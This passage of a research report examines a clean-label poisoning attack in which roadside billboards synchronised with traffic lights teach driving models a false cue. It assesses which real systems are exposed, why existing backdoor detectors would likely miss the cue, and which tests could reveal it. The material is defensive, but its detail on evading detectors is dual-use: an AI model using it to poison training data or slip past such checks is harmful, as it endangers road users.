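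The size of the cue cannot explain much of the difference. A billboard is large, but the researchers cropped their pictures to the face, so sunglasses also take up a good part of each one. In tests with digitally edited images, Dao and colleagues compared all seven accessories on two pairs of volunteers and found no simple relation between size and success. A face mask, one of the largest, succeeded 93.7% of the time for one pair and 58.5% for the other. A smaller fake beard succeeded 71.1% of the time for the first pair and 97.8% for the second.

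How clearly the core feature appears in the image probably matters more. Sunglasses hide part of a face, but the rest is sharp and close to the camera. The networks reached over 99% accuracy on the volunteers within ten passes through the data. A traffic light can be a few pixels in a wide street view, and Patel and colleagues' network began fine-tuning with far more errors that a cue could help correct.

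A related difference is how much evidence the cue has to override. In the naive attack, the sunglasses must outweigh a face that the network can usually still recognise. The training data contained no pictures labelled according to the sunglasses instead of the face, unlike the wrongly labelled data in the accessory experiments of Wenger and colleagues. For a two-class classifier with 99% accuracy, the linear calculation for rare cues with correct labels gives a conflict accuracy of about 97%, even if the cue is very strong. This fits the zeros in the table. The billboard, by contrast, had to outweigh a lamp that was sometimes clear and sometimes barely visible.

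The billboard attack also gave every class its own cue. In the switch stage, each animal appears with another animal's light instead of its own, which adds evidence for a wrong answer and removes some for the right one. In the naive attack, only the target class had an accessory during training, so pictures of the source class had no familiar cue to remove.

Given these differences, the simulator result and the failure of the sunglasses don't contradict each other, but no study has varied the differences one at a time. It would help to test the naive attack on small or distant faces, for example, or with every volunteer having their own accessory.

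The four zeros are not a general rule, since networks have learned accidental cues from correctly labelled photographs and chest X-rays without any attacker.

### The billboard attack on real footage

Searches of the preprint literature found no study that repeats the billboard attack on real road footage, though one may exist elsewhere. The physical road experiments described above are not a substitute, because their attackers had access to the training data or the model.

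Inserting pictures of a billboard into recorded drives would be an easy intermediate step, and the face studies suggest how far to trust it. In the 2020 study by Wenger and colleagues, networks trained on digitally added sunglasses or bandanas responded to real ones about as often as to digital ones. Dao and colleagues got less consistent results when they prepared their edited-pixel attack with digital sunglasses instead of real ones. Success fell from 100% to 98.0% for one pair but from 99.4% to zero for another. An attack might therefore fail with inserted billboards but still work with a real screen. It might also succeed partly because of traces of the editing, such as unnaturally sharp edges, that a camera would not record on a street.

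## Which real systems would be exposed?

A billboard can poison a driving system only if its picture reaches the model during training. A car has to record the junction, the developer has to keep the images, and the network's input has to include the part of the view that contains the billboard. The label also has to stay correct, or the link between picture and colour is lost. Companies have published a good deal about how they collect and label data, but we can only infer how their models would respond to a synchronised billboard.

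### Which journeys and images reach the training set?

Getting the cue recorded is probably the easiest step. More than 8 million vehicles upload data every day to one maker of driver-assistance technology, according to Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026). The open-source driver-assistance system openpilot also uploads driving data by default, and its developers train models on it, though users can switch uploading off, according to the *openpilot Documentation*.

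Developers train on only some of what they record. Mobileye considers most driving data, including ordinary traffic-light driving, too routine to improve performance much on rare cases. Its Meteor software finds situations in which the system fails repeatedly, then collects similar examples for training. Waymo, the robotaxi company, describes a comparable process in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). Its Critic software flags poor driving in the fleet's recordings, and Waymo generates better behaviour for the same events to use as training data.

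The billboard causes no mistakes during the bait stage, so a filter that selects failures would not select images because of it. The filter might still select images of the junction for another reason, such as a lamp that is hard to see, and a cue helps the network most in those images. After the switch, the filter would help the defender, because the car's mistakes would bring conflict images into the training set with corrected labels, but only after the car had made those mistakes on the road.

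Other filters select clips that show decisions instead of failures. For *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a driving model from the chip company NVIDIA, researchers chose clips that contain an explicit driving decision, such as stopping for a traffic light. The key frame comes half a second before the car starts to slow down, or when the light turns yellow or red, whichever is later. A synchronised billboard would change at about the same moment, so this filter would tend to keep the cue. The filter applies only to the training clips that receive written explanations of the driving.

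### How much of the image does the classifier see?

Many driving systems use a map to find the traffic light before they classify its colour. Google researchers described an early version in *Traffic Light Mapping and Detection*. They mapped more than 4,000 lights in three dimensions so a car could predict where each one would appear in its camera image. *Robust Traffic Light and Arrow Detection Using Digital Map with Spatial Prior* outlines the usual sequence, in which the software crops a search region from the image, finds possible lights inside it and classifies their state.

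The open-source driving system Autoware documents each of these steps:

1. A map-based detector calculates where the lights should appear and adds a margin for calibration errors and vibration.
2. A second detector, a neural network fine-tuned on about 17,000 images of Japanese traffic lights, uses the camera image and these regions to locate each light more exactly.
3. The classifier receives only a cropped image around the light, at 128 × 128 or 224 × 224 pixels depending on the network, and returns its colour and shape.

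Under the default settings, little of the street remains in the crop. The settings allow for a total error of one degree in the camera's direction and, assuming the unit is metres, half a metre in sideways position. If half of each error applies on either side, the first region extends about 0.6 metres beyond the light at a distance of 35 metres, and about 2 metres beyond it at the maximum range of 200 metres. The second detector normally narrows this further. A billboard several metres to the side would be outside the crop, so the classifier could not learn to use it. The simulated network of Patel and colleagues, by contrast, received the whole frame.

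A crop still contains whatever is directly behind the light, and the crop itself can be in the wrong place. Apollo's *Traffic Light Perception*, which documents an early release of another open driving platform, warns that errors in the map, the calibration or the car's estimated position can shift the light's predicted location. Apollo therefore searches a larger region around that location. The region may include a billboard, but the detector's task is to find the light, and a picture that changes with the light's colour does little to help with that.

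Apollo uses a telephoto camera for distant lights, which makes the lamp appear larger and easier to read, so a cue should help the network less. Autoware uses a neural network by default, but it also offers a classifier that recognises colours by fixed ranges of hue, saturation and brightness and so has no learned weights to poison.

Apollo also corrects its readings over time, for example by changing any yellow that follows red back to red until green appears. This rule would not reliably catch the errors in the billboard experiment, because a classifier that completely followed the switched pictures would give wrong answers in the normal order.

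Cropping may also be less common in newer systems. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the industry used to rely on specialised modules, such as one that recognised when a light turned green. Waymo now prefers fewer, larger models and wants the data to determine what is relevant, rather than assumptions built in by people. A crop around the light is one such assumption. Waymo still uses detailed maps as an additional input, but it does not specify there whether any part of its system classifies a crop, so it is unclear how much a billboard could influence the model.

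Only Waymo's cameras can detect a traffic light's colour, so its other sensors could not correct a misreading. A separate validation layer checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws, but it would need an independent reading of the light to catch a car about to run a red. In Waymo's 2025 description, the main model produces some of the signals used for validation. If the light's colour is among them, a poisoned model could corrupt the check as well, but Waymo does not say whether it is.

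### Who or what supplies the label?

Patel and colleagues took their labels from the simulator. On real streets, software often does the labelling, and some methods don't use images of the lamp. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) introduces the nuPlan dataset, whose labelling software marks a light as green when vehicles are moving along the lane it controls. The software runs after the drive, so it can use each vehicle's later movements as well as its earlier ones. *Improving Traffic Signal Data Quality for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset* (2025) fills in and corrects light states in a similar way, using maps, vehicle movements and knowledge of signal timing.

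The attack needs correct labels, so labels inferred from movement, which a billboard cannot corrupt, do not prevent it. Labelling from movement could even strengthen the model's reliance on the cue, because it can supply the right colour for images in which the lamp is too small or too bright to read. In the linear example, a few such images were enough to keep the cue in the model permanently. Both datasets are used mainly for research on predicting and planning movement, so they are not evidence that companies train image classifiers on such labels.

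*CoVLA* (2024), a dataset for models that combine vision, language and driving, used a neural network to label traffic lights. A labeller that relies on the lamp will probably miss some distant lights, which would leave fewer labelled images in which only the billboard is clear. But if the labeller had learned to follow the billboard, its errors after the switch would enter the next training set as labels.

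Waymo also uses automatic labellers before it retrains its models, but does not explain how they read traffic lights. It trains large "teacher" models, then uses them to train smaller ones that can run in a car. A smaller model could pick up a cue that its teacher had learned, although Waymo reports no such case.

### How much does data from other places dilute the cue?

Large companies train on far more data than the two simulated towns supplied. According to NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026), the company trained its Alpamayo 2 Super driving model on about 115,000 hours of video. In the smallest version of the simulated attack, the three billboards appeared in about 50 seconds of recording, which would be roughly one part in 8 million of that collection. NVIDIA's separate public dataset has 1,700 hours from more than 2,500 cities, an average of at most about 41 minutes per city. Dilution protects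 a model only to the extent that the cue's share of the data matters, not just the number of examples that contain it.

Local fine-tuning removes much of this dilution. Autoware's *Training and deploying models* explains how operators can train its traffic-light classifier on their own images. The developers fine-tuned the version they supply on 58,600 images of Japanese lights, but the sample dataset for new users has only 1,045 images. In a local dataset of that size, a few junctions could easily account for a large share of the images.

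Autoware's documentation describes training on local data with cropped images, while NVIDIA's describes training on data from many places with a view of the whole scene. A system would be most exposed if a whole-scene model were fine-tuned on recordings from a small area, as in the simulated attack. This combination is realistic because NVIDIA publishes tools for fine-tuning Alpamayo and expects developers to derive smaller in-car models from it. NVIDIA does not report how many developers fine-tune Alpamayo or how varied their data is.

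### Models that learn from drivers' actions

An end-to-end driving model turns camera images directly into a planned path. Alpamayo, for example, takes video from several cameras, the car's recent motion and optional text, and predicts where the car should be over the next 6.4 seconds. Much of the training for such models consists of imitating what drivers did, which requires no labels for traffic lights. If drivers stop when a billboard shows a cat and go when it shows a dog, the model can predict their actions from the billboard as accurately as from the traffic light.

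Imitation learning has a known weakness of this kind. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates it with a network that learns to drive from images of the windscreen and dashboard. An indicator on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network can predict braking accurately from the indicator. On the road, it then brakes only when the indicator is already on. A network trained without the dashboard in view has to learn from the road and drives better.

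*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* describes video-game experiments in which the player's previous action was printed as a small number on the screen. In Pong, the network that saw the number was better at predicting an expert's moves in held-out recordings but worse at playing the game. The paper also cites an earlier driving experiment in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A network with access to the car's past path predicted held-out driving better than one without it, but averaged 6.49 collisions, compared with 3.38 for the other network. The collision counts varied widely, but the network without the past path also drove farther and needed fewer interventions.

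A network's reliance on the billboard is harder to notice than reliance on the brake indicator. The indicator is an effect of braking, so the correlation fails as soon as the network has to decide when to brake. The billboard follows the traffic light whoever is driving, so a test drive through the poisoned streets could go well for as long as the attacker kept the original pairing.

*Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) calls causal confusion a persistent challenge and lists several partial remedies. One randomly hides the car's past motion during training, which helps keep the model from copying earlier actions but would leave a billboard in view. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) says that models with a language component drive better, but that the improvement may come from causal reasoning or from new shortcuts, and standard driving scores do not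 show which. Training on written explanations may not help much either. If the text for an image reads "stop because the light is red", the billboard predicts that sentence as well as it predicts the stop.

*Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) argues that training statistics alone cannot separate a true cause from a correlate that holds in every environment. A few billboards in a worldwide dataset fall well short of that condition, but a local dataset with one at every junction would meet it. The paper also notes that common error scores for planned paths change little when the camera input is removed, because they depend mostly on the car's own motion. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to read the lamp.

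None of these studies tested a synchronised billboard. They document the general weakness, and extending it from a dashboard indicator to a roadside display is an inference.

### Laboratory attacks on commercial cars

Attacks that work on research models can fail on commercial products. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four car models from 2023 and 2024 with stickers designed to hide stop signs and speed-limit signs. They reproduced three published attacks, designing the stickers on publicly available networks because they had no access to the cars' software. Of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and network, 28 failed in all three attempts. The other two, both against stop signs with the same car, succeeded every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original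 papers.

One likely reason is that the cars remember signs. The researchers showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded to the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed every time the car might detect it, while an attack that creates a false sign has to succeed only once. If the car has five independent opportunities to detect the sign and the attack has a 50% chance of success at each, the hiding attack succeeds about 3% of the time (0.5⁵) and the false-sign attack about 97% (1 − 0.5⁵).

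The same design can therefore block one attack and help another, so accuracy on single images is a poor measure of the danger to a car. Wang and colleagues found that some attacks with reported success rates of 50% to 90% succeeded at most 6.6% of the time when the tests accounted for this memory, even when the attacker had full access to the network.

The low success rate does not carry over directly to data poisoning. All the tests attacked models that were already trained, using stickers designed for other networks. A billboard in the training data avoids this mismatch because the victim's own network learns the cue. Traffic lights also change, so a car cannot just remember the first colour it sees until it has passed the junction. The tests were limited to sunny afternoons on a rooftop car park at 5 miles per hour.

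### Fixed cameras and robots

A model that keeps training on images from one fixed camera could be more exposed than one in a car, because all its new images show the same place. An object in view that changed in step with the label could appear in every one of them. A warehouse or delivery robot that learns from its own route would be similarly exposed, since its images would vary only slightly more. The risk would be smaller if the developer mixed in images from other sites or trained only on a close crop of the relevant object. These are inferences from how training works, not documented weaknesses in particular products.

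## Why do standard backdoor detectors struggle with it?

Patel and colleagues didn't test any detectors against their billboards, so the argument that existing detectors would struggle is based on how those detectors work and how they performed against other attacks.

The two simplest checks would miss the cue. A label audit finds no errors, and accuracy on held-out images from town B should stay high because the billboards in them still show the bait-stage pairing. Abbasi and colleagues conclude that defences against clean-label attacks have to look for anomalies in the network's internal features or in how training progresses.

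### Is the cue a trigger or a natural feature?

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that no detector can work without assumptions about the data or the attack. Many detectors borrow from robust statistics, where a share 1 − ε of the data comes from a known distribution and an attacker chooses the rest. If the clean data is roughly normally distributed, points that do not fit stand out. But nobody has a comparable description of photographs, so a trigger is just one more feature that some pictures have and others lack.

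To illustrate this, the researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in the ImageNet training set and left the labels correct. The trained network was more likely to answer "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. A cat in a hat is unusual but plausible, and it is not obvious that a detector should flag one. Their second example involves no attacker. Networks trained on unmodified ImageNet tend to answer "tennis ball" when someone adds a ball to another picture. Deer antlers have a similar effect on networks trained on CIFAR-10.

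This argument applies even more strongly to the billboard than to the hats, because nobody pasted the billboard into the image. Streets also contain ordinary objects that change in step with a traffic light, such as pedestrian signals and the brake lights of waiting cars. A billboard differs from a pedestrian signal in who controls it, and no statistic of the recorded pixels can measure that difference.

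Standard detectors rely on general assumptions, and the argument does not rule out detectors that rely on a suitable, more specific one. For example, the developer of a traffic-light classifier knows that the lamp determines the label, and could use this knowledge in tests that alter or hide parts of the scene.

### Separable representations

The later layers of a network turn each image into a list of numbers, called its representation. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) proposes a detector that relies on poisoned and clean images of a class having clearly different representations. The trigger alone is strong evidence for the class, so training should amplify its effect on the representation. The detector finds the direction in which the representations of a class vary most, then removes the images that lie furthest along it. Activation clustering, a related method, sorts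 the representations into groups and treats a small separate group as poisoned.

A short calculation shows when this could work against billboards. Suppose a share ε of the images of one colour contains the cue, and the cue shifts the representation by a distance d. The variance along the direction of the shift is then

σ² + ε(1 − ε)d²

where σ² is the ordinary variance in that direction. With three of 37 lights poisoned, ε(1 − ε) is about 0.07. With 18 poisoned it is almost 0.25, the maximum, but the two groups are then nearly the same size, so their sizes do not reveal which is poisoned. With all 37 poisoned it is zero, because every image contains the cue and there is no clean group to compare. The attack that did the most damage is therefore invisible to this kind of detector.

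Even with three billboards, the shift would have to stand out from natural variation. Each junction supplied about 335 images of each colour, many nearly identical, and the images ranged from close views to views from 35 metres. A detector could easily split the images by distance or junction instead of by whether they contain a billboard.

Wenger and colleagues found that photographs poisoned with real objects are hard to separate from clean ones, even when the poisoned photographs are mislabelled. On their face networks, spectral signatures identified 41% to 45% of the poisoned photographs, depending on the accessory, and activation clustering identified 41% to 54%. Activation clustering also wrongly flagged 58% to 74% of the clean ones. Removing the photographs flagged by spectral signatures and retraining the network reduced the attack's success by less than 2%. Clean and poisoned photographs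 activated overlapping sets of neurons, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.86. The researchers suggest that networks already represent everyday objects but not artificial pixel patterns.

### Small triggers and stable answers

Neural Cleanse, another detector in that study, inspects the trained model instead of the training images. It searches for a small change that would make the model assign any image to a given class, and reports a backdoor if one class needs an unusually small change. It flagged 60% of the models with backdoors triggered by dot stickers, 30% for white tape, 10% for sunglasses and none for the bandana or the two tattoos.

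This search is poorly suited to finding a billboard, which covers many pixels and moves and grows in the image as the car approaches. Each of the three colours also has its own picture, so no class would stand out from the others. Attacks with several triggers or several target classes are difficult for other detectors too. *RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) excludes these attacks because detecting them remains a challenge even without a formal guarantee.

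While the model is in use, STRIP blends each incoming image with clean ones and raises an alarm if the model's prediction hardly changes, since a strong trigger should survive the blending. With its threshold set for 5% false alarms, it caught only 11% to 41% of the faces with accessories. Wenger and colleagues explain that the accessories became hard to see in the blended images. A billboard might remain visible, but in the switch stage it conflicts with the lamp, which should make the prediction less stable than usual, while STRIP flags only unusually stable predictions.

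### Examples that do not help on clean data

Inverse self-paced learning, a detector that Khaddaj and colleagues tested, makes no assumptions about the trigger's appearance. It assumes that training on poisoned images doesn't improve accuracy on clean ones. This is reasonable for a picture of a horse labelled "dog", which teaches the network nothing useful about real dogs. But an image of a billboard beside a green light also shows one of town B's lamps, correctly labelled, and the network needed such images to adapt to the town. If there were few billboards, the poisoned images would probably improve accuracy on clean ones, so the detector would have no basis for rejecting them. If billboards were everywhere, the network might learn less about the lamps, but the developer would have no clean images from the town for comparison.

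Certified defences guarantee correct answers up to a certain amount of poison. One divides the training images among many models and takes a vote, so that each poisoned image can affect only one model. This method relies on the assumption that features found in many images are enough for good accuracy, which Khaddaj and colleagues consider unrealistic because some useful features are rare. In tests by Lin and colleagues with 50 models and nine wrong labels, the method could guarantee correct answers for only 56.2% of CIFAR-10 images. Three billboards would appear in about 3,000 images. If the developer divided the data at random, each of the 50 models would receive about 60 of those images.

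### Searching for the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They reason that any stronger feature would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to remove the weaker one first.

They define a feature φ as any yes-or-no property of an image, such as whether it contains a hat. Its support is the set of training images that have the property. Its strength is the benefit of adding one more such image to the training set. To make this precise, let g(k) be the average margin on images with the feature after training on a set that contains exactly k other images with it. The margin measures how clearly the model prefers the correct label, or the attacker's label if the attacker changed it. The strength is then

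s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

For an ordinary backdoor, g(0) is low because a model that has never trained on the trigger does not give the attacker's label. The margin is high after the model trains on all the poisoned images, so the strength must be large somewhere in between.

The defender does not know which feature to measure, so the method searches for a group of images that strongly support one another:

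1. Train many models, each on a random half of the dataset. The researchers trained 100,000 for each experiment.
2. For each training image z, fit a linear formula that predicts the margin on z from which other images were in the training set. The formula gives every image a weight, which is large if including that image raises the margin on z.
3. Look for a group G in which the images have large weights for one another. The estimated strength of the group's shared feature is the average, over all z in G, of the mean weight of images inside G minus the mean weight of images outside it.
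4. Finding the best group exactly is computationally intractable. The method therefore starts from random groups and repeatedly swaps images in and out while this improves the result. It does so 1,000 times for each of several group sizes.
5. Score each image by how often it ends up in the final groups, remove the highest-scoring 10% and train a new model.

If the linear formulas are accurate enough and the trigger is stronger than every other feature by a large enough margin, the best group in step 3 is exactly the set of poisoned images. The practical search in step 4 is not guaranteed to find that set.

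The researchers tested the method in eight experiments on CIFAR-10 with a small residual network. The table shows five of them. It gives accuracy on test images with the trigger after each detector had removed the examples it flagged, so a higher number means a better defence.

| Attack and poison ratio | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | Inverse self-paced learning | Strongest feature |
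|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, 1.5% | 19.9% | 19.7% | 31.0% | 86.2% | 85.1% |
| Wrong labels, 5% | 10.7% | 10.8% | 13.3% | 85.2% | 83.7% |
| Correct labels, images also altered to hide natural features, 5% | 41.9% | 51.1% | 85.6% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| Correct labels, trigger only, 5% | 71.7% | 73.3% | 82.7% | 82.3% | 84.0% |
| Correct labels, trigger only, 10% | 52.1% | 56.8% | 71.9% | 71.3% | 84.7% |

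In the rows with correct labels, the ratio probably refers to the target class. A tenth of CIFAR-10 is an entire class, and removing all of it would have lowered accuracy by much more than the 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points that the new method lost on clean images across the eight experiments.

The last two rows are closest to the billboard attack, because the attacker only added a cue to correctly labelled images. In the final row, the strongest-feature method did clearly better than the others. This result is encouraging, but it might not carry over to the traffic lights, for several reasons.

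The argument for a strong trigger starts from a low g(0), but the network that Patel and colleagues fine-tuned on clean data already classified 98.25% of the images correctly with billboards in view. Adding billboard images to its training set could still raise the margin, as the trigger images did in the last two rows, though with less room for improvement.

Having many poisoned images can also make them harder to detect. In one experiment with wrong labels and a 5% poisoning ratio, each random half of the dataset contained about 1,250 poisoned images. The network learned the trigger so thoroughly from these that one more example made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. The strength estimates separated poisoned from clean images with an AUC of only 0.609, where 0.5 is chance. Training on 30% of the dataset instead of half raised the AUC to 0.993. Three billboards already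 supply about 1,000 images per colour, mostly near-copies, so their measured strength could also be close to zero.

Successive images from one junction are a further problem because they are near-copies, which help the network classify one another whether or not there is a billboard. The search might therefore pick out a group of images from an ordinary junction. The experiments did not test this because CIFAR-10 consists of separate photographs.

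Removing the suspect images would be practical if only three lights had billboards. But if all 37 did, the cue for green would appear in every image of a green light from town B, and removing those images would leave the developer with none.

### Detection rates against other attacks

Lin and colleagues compared 12 existing detectors with their own method, RPP, on CIFAR-10. The table shows results for two attacks. The first is of the yellow-square type, with wrong labels, but uses a chessboard pattern as the trigger. The second is Narcissus, the clean-label attack by Zeng and colleagues. Each cell gives the share of poisoned images the detector found, then the share of clean images it wrongly flagged.

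| Detector | Pattern with wrong labels, equal classes | Narcissus, equal classes | Narcissus, largest class 200 times the smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 93.1% / 5.6% | 12.1% / 8.5% | 0.0% / 0.3% |
| Activation clustering | 97.8% / 2.8% | 9.3% / 26.7% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| ASSET | 89.9% / 17.8% | 92.1% / 4.3% | 2.0% / 1.3% |
| RPP | 98.5% / 5.9% | 96.1% / 19.6% | 56.7% / 23.2% |

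With classes of equal size, ASSET and RPP found nearly all the Narcissus images, while the two older methods missed about nine in ten. *ASSET* (2023) describes a detector that trains a model with opposing goals so that it behaves differently on clean and poisoned images. The paper reports that earlier detectors did poorly or could not be used when a developer adapts a pretrained model, as in the billboard attack. It also notes that its own method still lacks a thorough theoretical explanation.

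The last column shows how much the results depend on balanced data. The simulated traffic lights supplied equal numbers of each colour, which real ones would not. Even when the largest class was only ten times the size of the smallest, ASSET found just 51.7% of the Narcissus images.

The detectors would also raise many false alarms. If three lights had billboards and the rates for equal classes carried over, ASSET would flag about 4,250 of town B's 37,200 images, and about 65% of those would contain a billboard. RPP would flag about 9,600, and only 30% of those would contain one.

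Dao and colleagues got very different results with their edited photographs, which made a face network mistake one person in sunglasses for another. They tested four filters on one pair of volunteers. Without a filter, the attack succeeded 99.7% of the time.

| Filter | Poisoned photographs removed | Clean photographs removed | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 97.3% | 19.8% | 0.0% |
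| SPECTRE, a refinement of spectral signatures | 73.0% | 19.5% | 99.7% |
| Activation clustering | 62.2% | 15.8% | 99.7% |
| SCAN, a statistical test on representations | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% |

The percentages are consistent with a total of 37 poisoned photographs. If so, spectral signatures missed one, SPECTRE missed ten and activation clustering missed 14. The attack worked as well as before with only ten poisoned photographs left, so a filter can remove most of the poison without giving any protection. Four detectors that check images while the model is in use also failed. Three of them, including STRIP, caught none of the people in sunglasses. The fourth caught 79.6% of them but also flagged 65.3% of harmless images.

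Spectral signatures found 97% of the poison in one clean-label attack and 12% in another, so predicting the method's performance against a third is risky. Both attacks relied on calculated changes to pixels. Dao and colleagues attribute the visible separation between their clean and poisoned photographs to unnatural features in the edits. Images of a real billboard would contain no such edits.

Even a recent detector such as RPP depends on conditions that a billboard could break. RPP adds random noise to an image three times and averages the largest change in any class probability. The probabilities should change less for poisoned images, because a trigger is designed to work reliably. This could be true of some billboard images, since noise would obscure a distant lamp before it obscured a large picture. But a clear view of a nearby lamp should also give a stable prediction.

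The method comes with a mathematical guarantee of detection, but only for triggers within a certain range of sizes. The upper limit is

σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The probability of the attacker's chosen class is p with the trigger, and at most q without the trigger but with noise. In an ordinary backdoor, p is high and q is low, so the limit is large. A correctly labelled image of a green light is likely to be classified as green with or without the billboard. If p and q are both 99%, the limit is zero and the guarantee covers no billboard of any size.

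RPP also needs a set of clean images to set the threshold for flagging an image as too stable. Lin and colleagues used 100 images and chose a threshold that about 5% of them fell below. In theory, this should limit false alarms to about 6%, but the rate in the Narcissus test was 19.6%. This is probably because the network had trained on the images under inspection but not on the 100 clean ones, which would make its predictions more stable on the images it had trained on.

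For the traffic lights, the clean images would have to come from town B but contain no billboards. A developer who does not suspect the billboards would probably take the clean images from the same recordings. The threshold would then adjust to images with billboards, which would no longer look unusual. Lin and colleagues exclude attackers who can contaminate the clean set, but someone with billboards at all 37 lights would contaminate it automatically.

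## What tests would reveal the cue?

Tests on the images before training can show that something besides the lamp, such as a synchronised billboard, reveals the colour. After training, a developer can test whether the network relies on that information. Researchers appear to have tried only one of the tests below, the swap, on poisoned road images.

| Test | Must the tester suspect a particular cue? | Where researchers have tried it |
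|---|---|---|
| Hide the light and predict its colour | No | Medical images |
| Search for regions that change in step with the light | No | Proposal only |
| Remove the cue | Yes | Medical images |
| Swap the cue | Yes | Poisoned road images, in simulation |
| Hold out whole junctions | No | Clean road data, for a mapping task |
| Find the regions that influence the network | Sometimes | Photographs and medical images |

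### Hiding the traffic light

In the masked-light test, the developer covers the traffic light in every image and trains a separate model to predict its colour from the rest of the scene. If the model does better than a suitable baseline, something else in the scene reveals the colour. Covering the light also makes a weak cue easier to find, because the model has no stronger signal to learn from.

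Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, ran this kind of test on chest X-rays. They covered the lungs and trained networks to recognise five conditions from what remained. The lowest AUC was 0.74, for pneumonia (chance is 0.5). A simple baseline model trained on the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray scored 0.60 for pneumonia. A radiology resident found only two of the 35 conditions present in a sample of images without lungs. The networks were therefore probably using information that has little to do with diagnosis. The same test on eye photographs gave an AUC of 0.58 or 0.44, depending on the shape of the mask, so it does not give a positive result on every dataset.

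The mask itself can reveal the label. Sourget and colleagues also trained a network on cut-outs of the optic disc, the part of the eye that doctors examine for glaucoma. When they slightly enlarged the cut-outs in only the glaucoma images, the AUC rose to 1.0. Similarly, the position of a patch over just the lit lamp would reveal its colour, because red is at the top of a traffic light and green at the bottom. The mask should therefore cover the whole housing and have the same shape for every colour. Even then, reflections of the lamp on a wet road could reveal the colour.

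A suitable baseline is harder to choose for a street. Real lights spend little time on yellow, and cars waiting at red record many images, so a model can exceed one-in-three accuracy without using the scene. Other traffic also reveals the colour, and the labelling software in *Towards learning-based planning* relies on this. *Agent-aware State Estimation in Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) describes a junction where sun glare prevented a camera-based detector from finding the light for nine seconds, while a system that observed the other cars estimated its colour correctly throughout. A masked-light model would therefore beat simple guessing on most unpoisoned streets. A better baseline would predict the colour from the junction, the distance to the light, the car's speed and the movement of other vehicles, and only accuracy above it would need explaining.

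An average over the whole town could hide the effect of a few billboards. Suppose baseline accuracy is 60%, and billboards at three of the 37 lights raise it to 100% there. Overall accuracy rises only to about 63%, so the developer should report the results by junction. To locate the cue, the developer could enlarge the mask in steps, as Sourget and colleagues did with the lungs, and see where accuracy falls.

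### Searching for regions that change in step with the light

The synchrony test compares the appearance of each part of a junction with the recorded state of the traffic light. Because the car moves, software would first have to match each part across images. It would then check whether that part has one appearance when the light is red, another when it is yellow and a third when it is green.

Some regions will match by chance. Suppose an unrelated display chooses uniformly among three pictures each time the car observes it. There are six ways to pair three pictures with three colours. For a given pairing, the display has to show the right picture every time, which has probability (1/3)ⁿ for n independent observations. The probability that it matches under at least one pairing is therefore at most

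6 ÷ 3ⁿ

For ten observations, this probability is 6 ÷ 59,049, or about 0.0001, so searching 50,000 such regions could produce about five chance matches.

| Independent observations | Chance that one unrelated display matches, at most | Expected chance matches among 50,000, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 in 9 | 11,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 9,800 | 5 |
| 16 | 1 in 7 million | 0.007 |
| 20 | 1 in 580 million | 0.00009 |

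Twenty observations make chance matches negligible and leave some room for errors. If the software accepts up to two mismatches, to allow for a wrong label or a blurred picture, the expected number of chance matches is still only about 0.07.

The observations have to be independent, so successive images cannot be counted separately. At 60 images a second, a light that stays red for 30 seconds produces 1,800 images but only one observation. A van that parks beside the light during that time will match "red" in all of them. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023), on datasets for self-driving cars, notes that the overlap between successive images is especially strong near junctions, where cars stop or drive slowly. Successive changes of the light are also a poor substitute for separate visits, because signals and advertising displays both tend to run in a fixed order, and two unrelated cycles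 of similar length could stay in step for several minutes. It would be safer to take one observation from each of many visits at unrelated times, and to make sure that all three colours occur, because anything that never changes, such as a wall, would pass the test if every observation were red.

The simulated dataset may have been too small for this test at any single junction. Patel and colleagues collected about 1,000 images per light, or roughly 17 seconds of recording, and do not report how many changes of the light this covered. If each colour appeared in only one continuous stretch, the test would have three observations, and an unrelated display would have up to a 22% chance of passing. Combining three junctions with the same three pictures and the same pairing would give nine observations and reduce that chance to about 0.03%.

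Some regions pass because they do follow the light, such as a second traffic light facing the same road. Pedestrian signals and moving traffic often have only two states, such as walking and waiting, so the strict test would miss them, as it would any display with only two pictures. A looser test could look for regions that separate one colour from the other two. There are again six possible rules, but the chance of a match is at most 6 ÷ 2ⁿ. Among 50,000 regions, that gives up to 0.3 chance matches after twenty observations and 0.0003 after thirty.

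More observations cannot remove the innocent matches, because a billboard and a pedestrian signal can have the same statistics. A person has to decide which of the remaining regions belong to the junction. This should be manageable if the list is short, and a cat that appears only at red lights would be easy to recognise as suspicious.

### Searching a dataset for suspicious concepts

Another approach is to look for recognisable things that often appear with a label. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an image's representation as a short list of active concepts, such as "beach" or "turtle shell". To separate the concepts essential to each class from background ones, the method covers the part of the image where a concept appears and measures the effect on recognition. It then flags background concepts that are unusually strong in the class.

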